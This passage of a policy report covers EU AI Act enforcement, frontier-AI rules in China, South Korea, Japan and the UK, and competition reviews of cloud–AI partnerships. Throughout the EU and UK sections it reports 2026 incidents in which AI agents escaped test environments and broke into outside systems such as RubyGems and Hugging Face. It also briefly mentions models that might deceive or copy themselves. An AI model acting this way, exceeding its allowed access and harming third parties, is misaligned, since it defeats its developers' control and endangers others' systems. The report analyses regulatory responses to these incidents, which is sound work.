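The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law. A break-in by an AI agent that enters a software company's network and explores its systems does not clearly fit any of these categories.

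### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice turns these short legal duties into procedures. The European Commission (2024) planned to have it ready in May 2025, nine months after the Act entered into force, but independent experts finished it on 10 July, three weeks before the duties began. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is only for providers of systemic-risk models.

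A company that signs the safety chapter must first set out in a written framework how it will judge risks and at what point a risk becomes unacceptable. For each model, it then identifies the risks, tests for them and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must add safeguards or hold the model back. Outside evaluators should normally take part. The company sends the AI Office a report on the model, usually by the time of release, and monitors the model afterwards.

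The Code also fills much of the gap on incident reporting by naming serious cybersecurity breaches and setting deadlines. Each deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved.

| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
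| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The Code's biggest weakness is that companies choose their own limits on acceptable risk. However, they set out those limits in a written framework, which the AI Office can challenge if it allows too much risk.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the copyright rules. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

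Signing the Code mainly makes it easier for a company to show that it complies. Meta, which did not sign, has the same legal duties but must convince the AI Office that its own methods are adequate, while a signatory can point to steps the Commission has already accepted. The Commission can also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. However, Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice* notes that following the Code does not guarantee compliance.

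### What the Commission can do

The Commission acts through the AI Office, which can use increasingly severe measures:

1. **Ask questions.** Under Article 91 it can require documents and other information from a provider.
2. **Test the model.** If the answers are not enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so.
3. **Order changes.** It can tell a provider to comply with its duties or reduce a risk. In a serious case it can restrict the model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.
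4. **Impose a fine.** Under Article 101 it can fine a provider that broke the rules intentionally or negligently.

The maximum fine depends on T, the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year:

Maximum fine = 3% of T or €15 million, whichever is higher

The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is 3% of that, or €600 million. At a turnover of €500 million, 3% equals the fixed amount of €15 million. Below that turnover, the fixed amount is the maximum, so a start-up with a turnover of €100 million could in theory be fined 15% of its turnover. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so a small company would be unlikely to pay the maximum for a minor breach.

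A provider can also be fined for ignoring a request or giving a misleading answer. The Act sets the same penalty for this as for a breach of the safety duties, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. But the Commission would probably repeat an unanswered request before fining anyone, which Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes as the usual order.

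The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply before it imposes a fine. The company can then appeal to the EU's courts. This process is much slower and fairer to the company than the letter with which the US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in one evening.

Companies that build on a model can complain to the AI Office about its provider. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office has also opened a whistleblower channel and appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it can check the most advanced models without relying on their developers.

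### The first requests

The Commission sent its first formal requests in late August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, dates them to 24 August, while the law-firm article on Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, since Euractiv had already reported the requests on 26 August.

One set of requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models. Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that she wanted to know how the developers would stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access developers gave outside evaluators, what they did with the evaluators' advice, and how they monitored models after release. Some developers received no request because they were already in close contact with the Commission.

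The other set of letters went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Some news reports confused the two sets and wrongly implied that the EU was questioning more than 30 companies about rogue agents.

These requests followed the summer's disclosures that AI agents had entered outside systems during tests. Officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each briefed the Commission about incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

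However, OpenAI had not reported an incident in May, when its models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a site that distributes software for programmers. Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had never filed the report the Act required. If the Act covered the models involved, this is probably the simplest breach for the Commission to prove, because it would need to show only that OpenAI had a duty to report and did not do so.

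### From questions to planned proceedings

On 9 October Virkkunen convened the Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Punto Informatico reports that the AI Office followed the panel's advice when it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the break-ins. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, which relies on Euronews, reports that the Commission had found the companies' voluntary answers insufficient.

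OpenAI and Anthropic each received two requests and replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. The Commission asked about the number of incidents, any European victims, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments since the summer. The last question could matter most, because a company that had learned nothing from a break-in would find it hard to claim that it was managing its risks.

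On 4 December Bloomberg cited unnamed sources who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision could slip to January. In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies and had not announced any proceedings, so reports that called the October letters an "investigation" were premature. Even formal proceedings would not mean that the Commission had found a breach.

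*Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* (cash.ch) quotes Virkkunen as saying that companies' warnings about their own systems might be marketing, but that a company that considers its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. Keeping a model off the market would not have prevented the summer's break-ins, though, because they happened during testing. It might even put the model outside the Act's scope.

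### Does the Act cover models still in testing?

The companies' best defence is in the Act's wording. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Article 2(8) separately excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time, in the course of business, for distribution or use in the EU.

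OpenAI could use this argument for at least part of the Hugging Face attack. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) notes that OpenAI's technical report attributed the broadest confirmed role to a research model that existed only inside the company. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation and that nobody agrees on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models.

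The Commission has given two somewhat inconsistent answers about when the duties apply. It told Soares that they cover a model's "entire lifecycle", from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement. But a Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market, as he thought had happened with Hugging Face.

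The official's version makes practical sense, since a break-in harms its victim whether or not the model was on sale. But it has little support in the text, because a model that escapes has not been supplied to anyone in the course of business. The Commission would also have to show an effect in Europe, since Hugging Face is an American company.

There are at least three other arguments for applying the Act:

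- **Real-world testing.** The exclusion for research does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents certainly reached the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose. An accident in a badly sealed test environment is something else.
- **Internal use.** A developer may put an unreleased model to work writing code or doing research. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memo for the testing organisation Apollo Research, identifies four ways to read the Act as covering this, along with several objections. The argument is better for a model that staff rely on every day than for one in the middle of an evaluation.
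- **Models already on sale.** OpenAI and Anthropic both sell systemic-risk models in Europe, and Article 55 makes them assess risks that arise from development. The Commission could treat a break-in as evidence that a company's risk assessment for those models was poor.

The argument about models already on sale seems the strongest, because it does not depend on whether the Act covers unreleased models. It also resembles the failure of risk assessment during internal research that Bloomberg's sources described. The Commission would still have to connect the incident to a particular released model, and a court might not accept the connection if the two models shared little training and ran under different safeguards.

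The RubyGems incident took place in May and the attack on Hugging Face in July. The duties were already in force, but the Commission could not impose fines until August, and the companies could argue that it cannot punish earlier conduct. The Commission would have a stronger case over anything they failed to do afterwards, such as reassessing risks or answering its questions accurately.

It is also unclear what remedy would help. The Commission cannot withdraw a model that was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can say it has shut down the model and moved to another. He suggested that regulators consider restricting models' internet access until the developer has fixed the safety problem. That would address the cause more directly than a fine, but it would also involve EU regulators in supervising experiments in California.

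### Burdens on European developers

The objection that France, Germany and Italy raised in 2023 persisted. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, Airbus and ASML, asked the Commission to pause major parts of the Act for two years, saying that unclear and overlapping rules were making it harder for European companies to compete. The Commission kept the August 2025 date for general-purpose models. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the EU later postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring software, until December 2027 and August 2028.

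The safety duties affect very few European companies. Mistral is one of them, since Epoch AI estimates that its Mistral Large 2 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, twice the compute threshold. Mistral has far less revenue than OpenAI to pay for evaluators and lawyers, but the same threshold applies to both. A European developer also has to comply from the start to release a model in its home market, while an American one can release at home first and in Europe later.

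Most European AI companies, however, build on other companies' models, and Article 53 entitles them to information they would otherwise struggle to get from OpenAI or Google. Some of them want more enforcement. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe had met the Hugging Face attack with "silence". The Act probably burdens the few European companies trying to build frontier models, but their interests are not those of the whole industry.

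### American objections

President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. In July 2026, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under the Digital Markets Act, he said the EU was "robbing" American companies and would pay "a very big price". Formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic would probably bring a similar response, perhaps including tariffs.

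The safety duties fall mostly on American companies, mainly because they make most of the models above the threshold. The rules do not mention nationality, and Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Chinese companies also received requests in August. The complaint that the rules single out American companies would be more convincing if the Commission fined OpenAI for a missing report and ignored the same failure at Mistral or DeepSeek.

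American pressure could still affect enforcement, because the Commission has wide discretion over when to open a case and how large a fine to impose. Researchers and campaign groups wrote to the Commission before August, urging it to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. The six-month mark is 2 February 2027, shortly after the latest date Bloomberg's sources gave for opening proceedings.

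## National rules in China, South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom

China's rules for chatbots took effect in August 2023, almost a year before the EU's AI Act entered into force. Developers need the regulator's acceptance before offering a chatbot to the public, and the regulator is mainly concerned with the content of the answers. South Korea's newer law imposes safety duties similar to the EU's, but its fines are very small. Japan's law relies on cooperation and has no penalties. The British government promised in 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models, but by early December 2026 it had not introduced a bill.

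### China: how a chatbot gets approval

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies in July 2023. According to Digital Policy Alert's *China*, an English translation, the measures aim to promote the healthy development of generative AI and protect national security, the public interest and the rights of citizens and organisations.

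The CAC already had a registration system it could use. Since March 2022, according to the law firm Han Kun (2026), companies have had to register recommendation algorithms that can sway public opinion. A similar duty has covered deepfakes and other synthetic media since January 2023.

The Measures describe a developer's duties in general terms. In February 2024 a Chinese standards committee published a technical document that set numerical requirements for many of them, and a national standard replaced it in November 2025. The figures below come from the 2024 document.

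1. **Check whether the rules apply.** They cover generative AI services for the public in mainland China. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people needs the full procedure, and a general chatbot plainly could.
2. **Vet the training data.** The developer must use lawful sources, respect intellectual property and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. Staff check at least 4,000 random items by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. If more than 5% of a source is illegal or harmful, the developer cannot use that source.
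3. **Assess the model's security.** The developer writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, then puts at least 1,000 of them to the model. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
4. **File the algorithm and the model.** The developer describes the algorithm in the CAC's online system. It also sends the regulator's local office its security assessment, test questions and list of blocked keywords. Officials can run their own tests before they accept the filing.
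5. **Monitor the service after launch.** If the chatbot produces illegal content, the developer must stop it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. It must also act against users who break the law with the service.

A company that builds an app on somebody else's filed model has a simpler registration to complete with the local regulator.

In China, a developer cannot lawfully launch a public chatbot until officials accept its filing. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were testing models from companies including ByteDance and Alibaba on politically sensitive questions. China's system is therefore much closer to licensing than the American review that critics call a de facto licence.

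### What the Chinese rules protect and leave out

The Measures require generated content to uphold "core socialist values". They ban content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. The same article combines these political controls with protections that many other governments would recognise, namely bans on obscenity, discrimination and the promotion of terrorism.

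Under the 2024 document, a model had to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but could refuse no more than 5% of a second set that it was supposed to answer. The second set included questions about China's political system, history and national heroes, so to meet the political requirements a developer had to train its model to give acceptable answers on these subjects rather than refuse every question about China.

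The Measures do not apply to research, or to companies that use generative AI without offering it to the public. They would not cover an unreleased model that broke into another company's systems during a test, although China's computer crime laws could still apply. The Measures also have no compute threshold and no specific duty to protect model weights. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, and it is unclear whether publishing weights for download counts as offering a service to the public.

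The official register of generative AI services has grown quickly. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), which summarises the regulator's figures, counts 748 filed services at the end of 2025, 446 of them from that year. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports another 48 in January and February, and Digital Policy Alert counts 72 more in March and April. The total was therefore 868 at the end of April 2026, if the regulator removed none. The approval procedure has not prevented a large market from developing, but the register does not show how many developers failed or gave up.

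Many other products seem to have launched without registering. The law firm Merits & Tree's bulletin for July 2026 reports that the first phase of a CAC clean-up campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules and removed over six million pieces of illegal information. The register had only about 1,400 entries in April, including apps built on filed models, so most of those products were presumably unregistered.

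### Labels, larger fines and human-like chatbots

Since 1 September 2025, Chinese services have had to give AI-generated content both a label that users can see or hear and a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. Social media platforms check the metadata and warn users when there are signs that a post is AI-generated. A user can ask for a file without the visible label but must then take responsibility for labelling it, and the provider keeps a record for at least six months. Unlike the 2023 watermarking promise to the White House, the rules cover text.

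Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law followed in January 2026. Merits & Tree's January bulletin describes them as a foundation for governing AI. The new article on AI is mostly a statement of policy that supports research and computing power and calls for stronger monitoring of risks. The larger fines will probably affect developers more than this article does, because the Interim Measures refer officials to the Cybersecurity Law for penalties. A company that fails to stop banned information from spreading can now be fined up to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million, if the consequences are especially serious.

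On 15 July 2026 China also began to regulate chatbots that imitate a human personality and form an emotional connection with users. The CAC's draft of December 2025 would have required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and to have a person take over the conversation if a user spoke of suicide. The South China Morning Post reported in July that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable human-like custom agents before the rules took effect. Some of these protections address the risk that people will come to depend on a chatbot, which the frontier safety rules in Europe and America barely cover.

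China has said much less about what a highly capable model could do on its own. The 2024 technical document told developers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy or modify themselves, or help someone make malware or biological weapons, but set no test for any of this. A voluntary national framework from September 2025 discusses loss of control in more detail. China has no publicly known binding rule comparable to the EU's duties on systemic-risk models. Officials may be reluctant to burden developers that US chip controls already hold back, but they have not ruled out new legislation. Merits & Tree's July bulletin notes that China's state planning agency wants to speed up work on a general AI law.

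### South Korea: safety duties with small fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, calls the country the first to set formal safety requirements for frontier models. The claim excludes the EU, whose own duties began five months earlier.

The Act covers three areas. It requires that users know when they are dealing with generative AI, sets separate rules for "high-impact" AI (such as software that helps decide who gets a loan), and creates safety duties for "high-performance" AI. The safety duties are the ones aimed at frontier developers.

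The threshold for these safety duties is 10^26 FLOP of training compute, the same figure Biden used for his reporting duty. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) describes compute as the test, but the US government's International Trade Administration also lists state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad effect on fundamental rights among the criteria. Under the longer list, the developer of a model like Grok-3, which exceeds the compute threshold by Epoch AI's estimate, could dispute whether the model meets the other criteria.

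In South Korea, a developer of a high-performance AI system may have to produce a risk management plan, protect users throughout the system's life and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft notice that specified how to identify, assess and reduce risks, how to manage incidents and when to report. As in the EU, the developer does most of the work and the government checks it afterwards.

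The Act applies to foreign companies whose systems affect users or markets in South Korea. A company without an office there must appoint a domestic representative if it meets any of the following thresholds, according to ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*:

- Its total annual revenue exceeds 1 trillion won, or about $700 million.
- Its revenue from AI services exceeds 10 billion won, or about $7 million.
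- It has at least a million daily users in South Korea.

OpenAI and Anthropic qualify under the first threshold alone. With a representative, the ministry has a contact in the country and does not have to request every document from a company in California.

South Korea's penalties are much weaker than the EU's. According to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*, the ministry can fine a company up to 30 million won, about $20,000, for failing to tell users about its AI, failing to appoint a representative or ignoring an order to correct a breach. A developer that neglects its safety plan therefore gets an order first and is fined only if it disobeys. For a company with revenue of 1 trillion won, the maximum fine is 0.003% of revenue, compared with 3% in the EU.

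Even these fines are on hold. The Ministry of Science and ICT promised a grace period of at least a year in its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*. The Seoul law firm Shin & Kim reports that the grace period also covers investigations and corrective orders, so developers are unlikely to face enforcement by the ministry before late January 2027. The delay fits the ministry's priorities, since Jie reports that the ministry designed the law primarily to help the domestic AI industry grow.

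After the grace period, a corrective order could still embarrass a company and worry its Korean customers. But a frontier developer would lose more money by delaying a launch for a day than by paying the fine for ignoring the safety duties.

### Japan: what happens when a developer refuses

Japan's parliament passed an AI promotion law in May 2025, and most of it took effect on 4 June. Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related* (2025) describes AI as a foundation for the economy and important to national security. The law aims to maintain Japan's ability to develop AI itself and to make its AI industry more competitive. It also recognises that AI can help people commit crimes, leak personal information or infringe copyright.

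Most of the Act sets out the government's duties, from sharing computing facilities to training specialists. Article 7 says that companies that develop or use AI "must cooperate" with official measures, and Article 13 requires the government to write guidelines. The guidelines from Japan's Cabinet Office (2026) also cover ordinary citizens, who are to use AI responsibly and learn enough about it to do so.

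Japanese officials have few options if a developer will not cooperate. Under Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act, they can study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, then give the developer guidance and advice. The AI Strategic Headquarters, a body of cabinet ministers under the prime minister, can ask a company for help when it considers this particularly necessary. A company can ignore the guidance or refuse the request without being fined, because the Act contains no penalties.

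The government may be able to name the company publicly. When the cabinet adopted the bill, The Japan Times (2025) reported that the bill would allow officials to investigate businesses and disclose their names as needed. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* gives Article 16 the same reading. The Act does not mention naming anyone. It lets the government provide information and take "other necessary measures", which is broad enough to support that reading but would leave a named company grounds to object.

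In October 2025 the Japanese government publicly asked OpenAI not to infringe Japanese copyrights with Sora 2, its video generator, after users made clips of well-known anime characters. OpenAI had already said it would give copyright owners more control, so the case is weak evidence that such requests work.

This approach suits companies that need good relations with the Japanese government, and Japanese firms have long followed informal guidance. It would do little about a foreign developer that refused to discuss a dangerous model. Japan could then use its copyright, privacy and criminal laws, but none of them specifically addresses the safety of frontier models. The Act requires the government to review how it is working, so parliament could add penalties later.

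### The United Kingdom's missing bill

The UK's new Labour government said in July 2024 that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. According to *The upcoming King's Speech*, a spring 2026 opinion article in Computer Weekly, a draft was due by the end of 2024. By March 2026, there was no bill or consultation.

The United Kingdom's first, narrow plan would have required companies to submit their models to the AI Security Institute, which tests models only with the companies' agreement, according to Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*. Ministers delayed it to stay in line with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, planned a broader bill that would also cover copyright. This tied a fairly simple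 duty on a few developers to a bitter dispute between AI companies and artists. In a survey that Mediafax cites, 88% of people in Britain wanted the government to have the power to stop the use of an AI product that poses a serious risk.

Break-ins by AI agents in summer 2026 revived the debate over AI legislation in the United Kingdom. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes a separate bill from Labour MP Alex Sobel that would ban the development of superintelligent AI. More than 70 members of both houses asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). The government said a ban was not the right approach, and bills from individual members rarely become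 law without government support.

Ministers preferred to add AI to a bill already in Parliament. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced plans to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, warned in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the duty to report might apply only to the victims of an incident, such as a water company, and not to the developer whose model caused it. A victim can report that someone broke in, but it may not know that an AI agent was responsible.

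On 18 November another committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked for a dedicated law. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including no legal right to examine models, no compulsory incident reports and no power to stop a release. The committee also wants controls on models that developers use internally.

A House of Commons select committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from the AI Security Institute. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the regulator could demand independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training and block a model's deployment. Rules that cover development as well as release would avoid the uncertainty the EU faces over models still in testing.

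The committee accepts that firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, and Britain would find it hard to pause training in California. Britain could still keep an untested model off its own market. Google DeepMind would be much easier to supervise because it has its headquarters in London, and it is one of the few frontier developers based outside the United States and China.

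Voluntary access also proved fragile in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing new American models, and that the institute regained access that autumn. A British law could have let ministers bar a model from sale until the institute had tested it. This would not have lifted the US ban, but it would have given developers a reason to press the US government for an exception.

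Burnham wants an international agreement first. On 30 November he told senior MPs that the government would use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at a summit in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and use of the technology for good. Burnham also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs.

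Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the UK government still has no timetable for an AI bill. In its reply to the human rights committee on 20 November, the government emphasised the role of existing regulators, such as those for data protection and equality.

It is sensible to consider waiting for common rules, which would be easier for developers to follow and harder to escape by moving abroad. But the G20 works by consensus, and its members include the United States. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Burnham accepted that governments might need to start putting safeguards in place before the summit. A British law on testing and incident reports would not hinder a later agreement,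 and it would give ministers something specific to propose to other G20 members.

### The four countries compared

| Country | What triggers the rules | Main duty on developers | Penalty | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | Security assessment, filing, control of content and training data, labels | Warnings, suspension of the service, fines under other laws | National security and political control, alongside development |
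| South Korea | Training compute of 10^26 FLOP, with further criteria | Risk management, user protection and reports to the ministry | Up to 30 million won, after a grace period | Growth of the AI industry, with basic safeguards |
| Japan | Developing or using AI in business | Cooperation with government measures | None, though officials may name a company | Development and use of AI |
| United Kingdom | No law specific to frontier models | None specific to frontier models | None specific to frontier models | Safety and security, through voluntary testing and a planned international agreement |

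## Competition inquiries into partnerships between AI developers and large technology companies

OpenAI and Anthropic trained their early frontier models in data centres owned by Microsoft, Amazon and Google. These companies were also among the two developers' largest investors and sold their own AI models. Competition authorities in the United States and Britain spent much of 2024 examining whether the investors had gained control of the developers without buying them, but did not undo any of the partnerships. The European Commission had more effect in a dispute over WhatsApp, ordering Meta to let rival chatbots back onto the app.

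### Influence without a takeover

In April 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and that he expected costs of $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Very few companies could supply that much money, and even fewer could also supply the chips. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) lists $13.75 billion of publicly reported investment by Microsoft in OpenAI. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, and Google had invested $2.55 billion.

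An investor can influence a developer that depends on it without owning a majority of the shares. It can provide part of its investment as computing time, insist on being the developer's only cloud supplier, or ask for advance notice of important decisions. It can also hire the developer's staff without buying the company. In March 2024 Microsoft recruited Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of the chatbot developer Inflection, along with most of his staff. Amazon and Google made similar deals that summer with the start-ups Adept and Character.AI.

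### What the FTC found

In January 2024, the FTC issued compulsory orders to the three investors and two developers under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. ITPro's *FTC announces probe into big name AI investments* reports that the agency wanted to know the strategic reasons for each deal and how the deals affected product releases and board discussions.

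The staff report of January 2025 describes "circular spending", in which the investor's money comes back to it as payment for cloud services. In its 2023 contract with Amazon, for example, Anthropic committed to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years, as much as Amazon's first investment. Google obtained a commitment of at least $3 billion, more than it had invested.

A made-up example shows why this is attractive. Suppose a cloud company spends 60 cents to provide each dollar's worth of computing. It invests $4 billion, and the developer spends all of it on the company's cloud:

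Cost of providing the service = 0.6 × $4 billion = $2.4 billion

The investor has paid $2.4 billion for a stake priced at $4 billion and gained a large customer. One cloud company in the study also noted that it could resell the computers or use them itself if its partner ran out of money. The arrangement isn't improper in itself, since the developer needs the computing anyway, but an investor without data centres cannot make the same offer.

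The partnerships also gave the investors information about their competitors. At least one cloud company saw its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends. At least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs, and at least one regarded its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. At least one developer could not release a new model on its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud.

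Leaving a partner would be slow and expensive. Software written for one company's chips may not run on another's, and Amazon and Google offered their chips only through their own clouds. OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later. The big partnerships also used so many chips that other developers could struggle to get them. One cloud company wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods.

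The staff neither called any of this illegal nor measured its effect on competition. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) supported publication but advised readers to skip the section on possible harms or read it with "tremendous skepticism". He was right that a quick study of three deals could not support broad conclusions about the industry. But the evidence about contracts and shared data is much firmer because it comes from the companies' own documents.

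Ferguson also thought that AI might be the greatest challenge yet to the dominance of the big technology companies, and that the FTC should stop those companies from controlling their challengers. He became chairman three days later. No government lawsuit over any of the three partnerships is publicly known, and the FTC's 2026 inquiry into AI developers concerns safety. Press reports in November 2024 described a separate antitrust investigation of Microsoft's cloud, software and AI businesses, which continued under Ferguson. In October 2025, consumers filed a class action in California, alleging that Microsoft's exclusive computing deal with OpenAI had restricted supply and raised the price of ChatGPT.

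### Four British merger decisions

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began with a general review of "foundation models", its term for large general-purpose models. By April 2024 it had counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. It published principles for the market, such as ready access to computing power and enough choice for customers. The principles were not binding, so the CMA turned to merger law.

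The CMA can review a deal only if one company has gained enough control over another. The target must also have enough British turnover, or the two companies must together supply more than 25% of some product or service. If the deal meets these conditions, the CMA then assesses whether it would harm competition.

| Partnership | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024: a merger, but cleared | Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much |
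| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024: outside the CMA's powers | Anthropic's British turnover and the companies' combined share of supply were too small |
| Alphabet and Anthropic | November 2024: outside the CMA's powers | Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025: outside the CMA's powers | Microsoft's influence had not grown into control |

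The CMA cleared Microsoft's deal with Inflection but decided, against Microsoft's position, that a team of employees and their know-how could count as a business. A company therefore cannot avoid British merger review simply by hiring a start-up's staff without buying its shares.

### How much control did Microsoft have over OpenAI?

British law recognises three levels of control. An investor with "material influence" can affect a company's commercial policy, for example by vetoing a proposal. An investor with "de facto control" can decide that policy. Legal control normally means owning a majority of the votes. The law firm Macfarlanes explains that an investor creates a new merger by moving from one level to the next.

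Microsoft accepted that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. The CMA did not investigate at the time because OpenAI was not selling anything in Britain, and by 2023 the deadline for reviewing Microsoft's acquisition of that influence had passed. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) therefore examined whether Microsoft had since moved from material influence to de facto control.

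The events of November 2023 gave the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) a reason to examine Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November, giving Microsoft less than an hour's notice. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any employee who wanted to follow him, and most of the staff threatened to leave. Altman returned within days. The CMA found that he might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but it described Microsoft as an influential participant that did not drive events. OpenAI's executives and staff had also put heavy pressure on the board.

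The CMA then examined three possible sources of control:

1. **Money and governance.** Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and used that position to exert considerable influence. But it could not appoint directors, and it had given up its right to a non-voting observer on the board in July 2024. OpenAI also raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, much of it from other investors.
2. **Computing power.** As OpenAI's only supplier, Microsoft could put it under significant pressure. In January 2025 the companies changed this arrangement to let OpenAI buy new capacity elsewhere if Microsoft declined to provide it. Microsoft remained the only supplier for OpenAI's API, the service that lets other companies build on its models.
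3. **Intellectual property.** Microsoft had an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology. In 2023 OpenAI discussed working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. OpenAI did, however, make a deal with Apple.

OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control. It later described Microsoft's position over five "critical inputs", but the CMA removed the details from the published decision. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" but could not decide OpenAI's policy. Since the level of control had not changed, the CMA had no merger to review and did not open a full inquiry.

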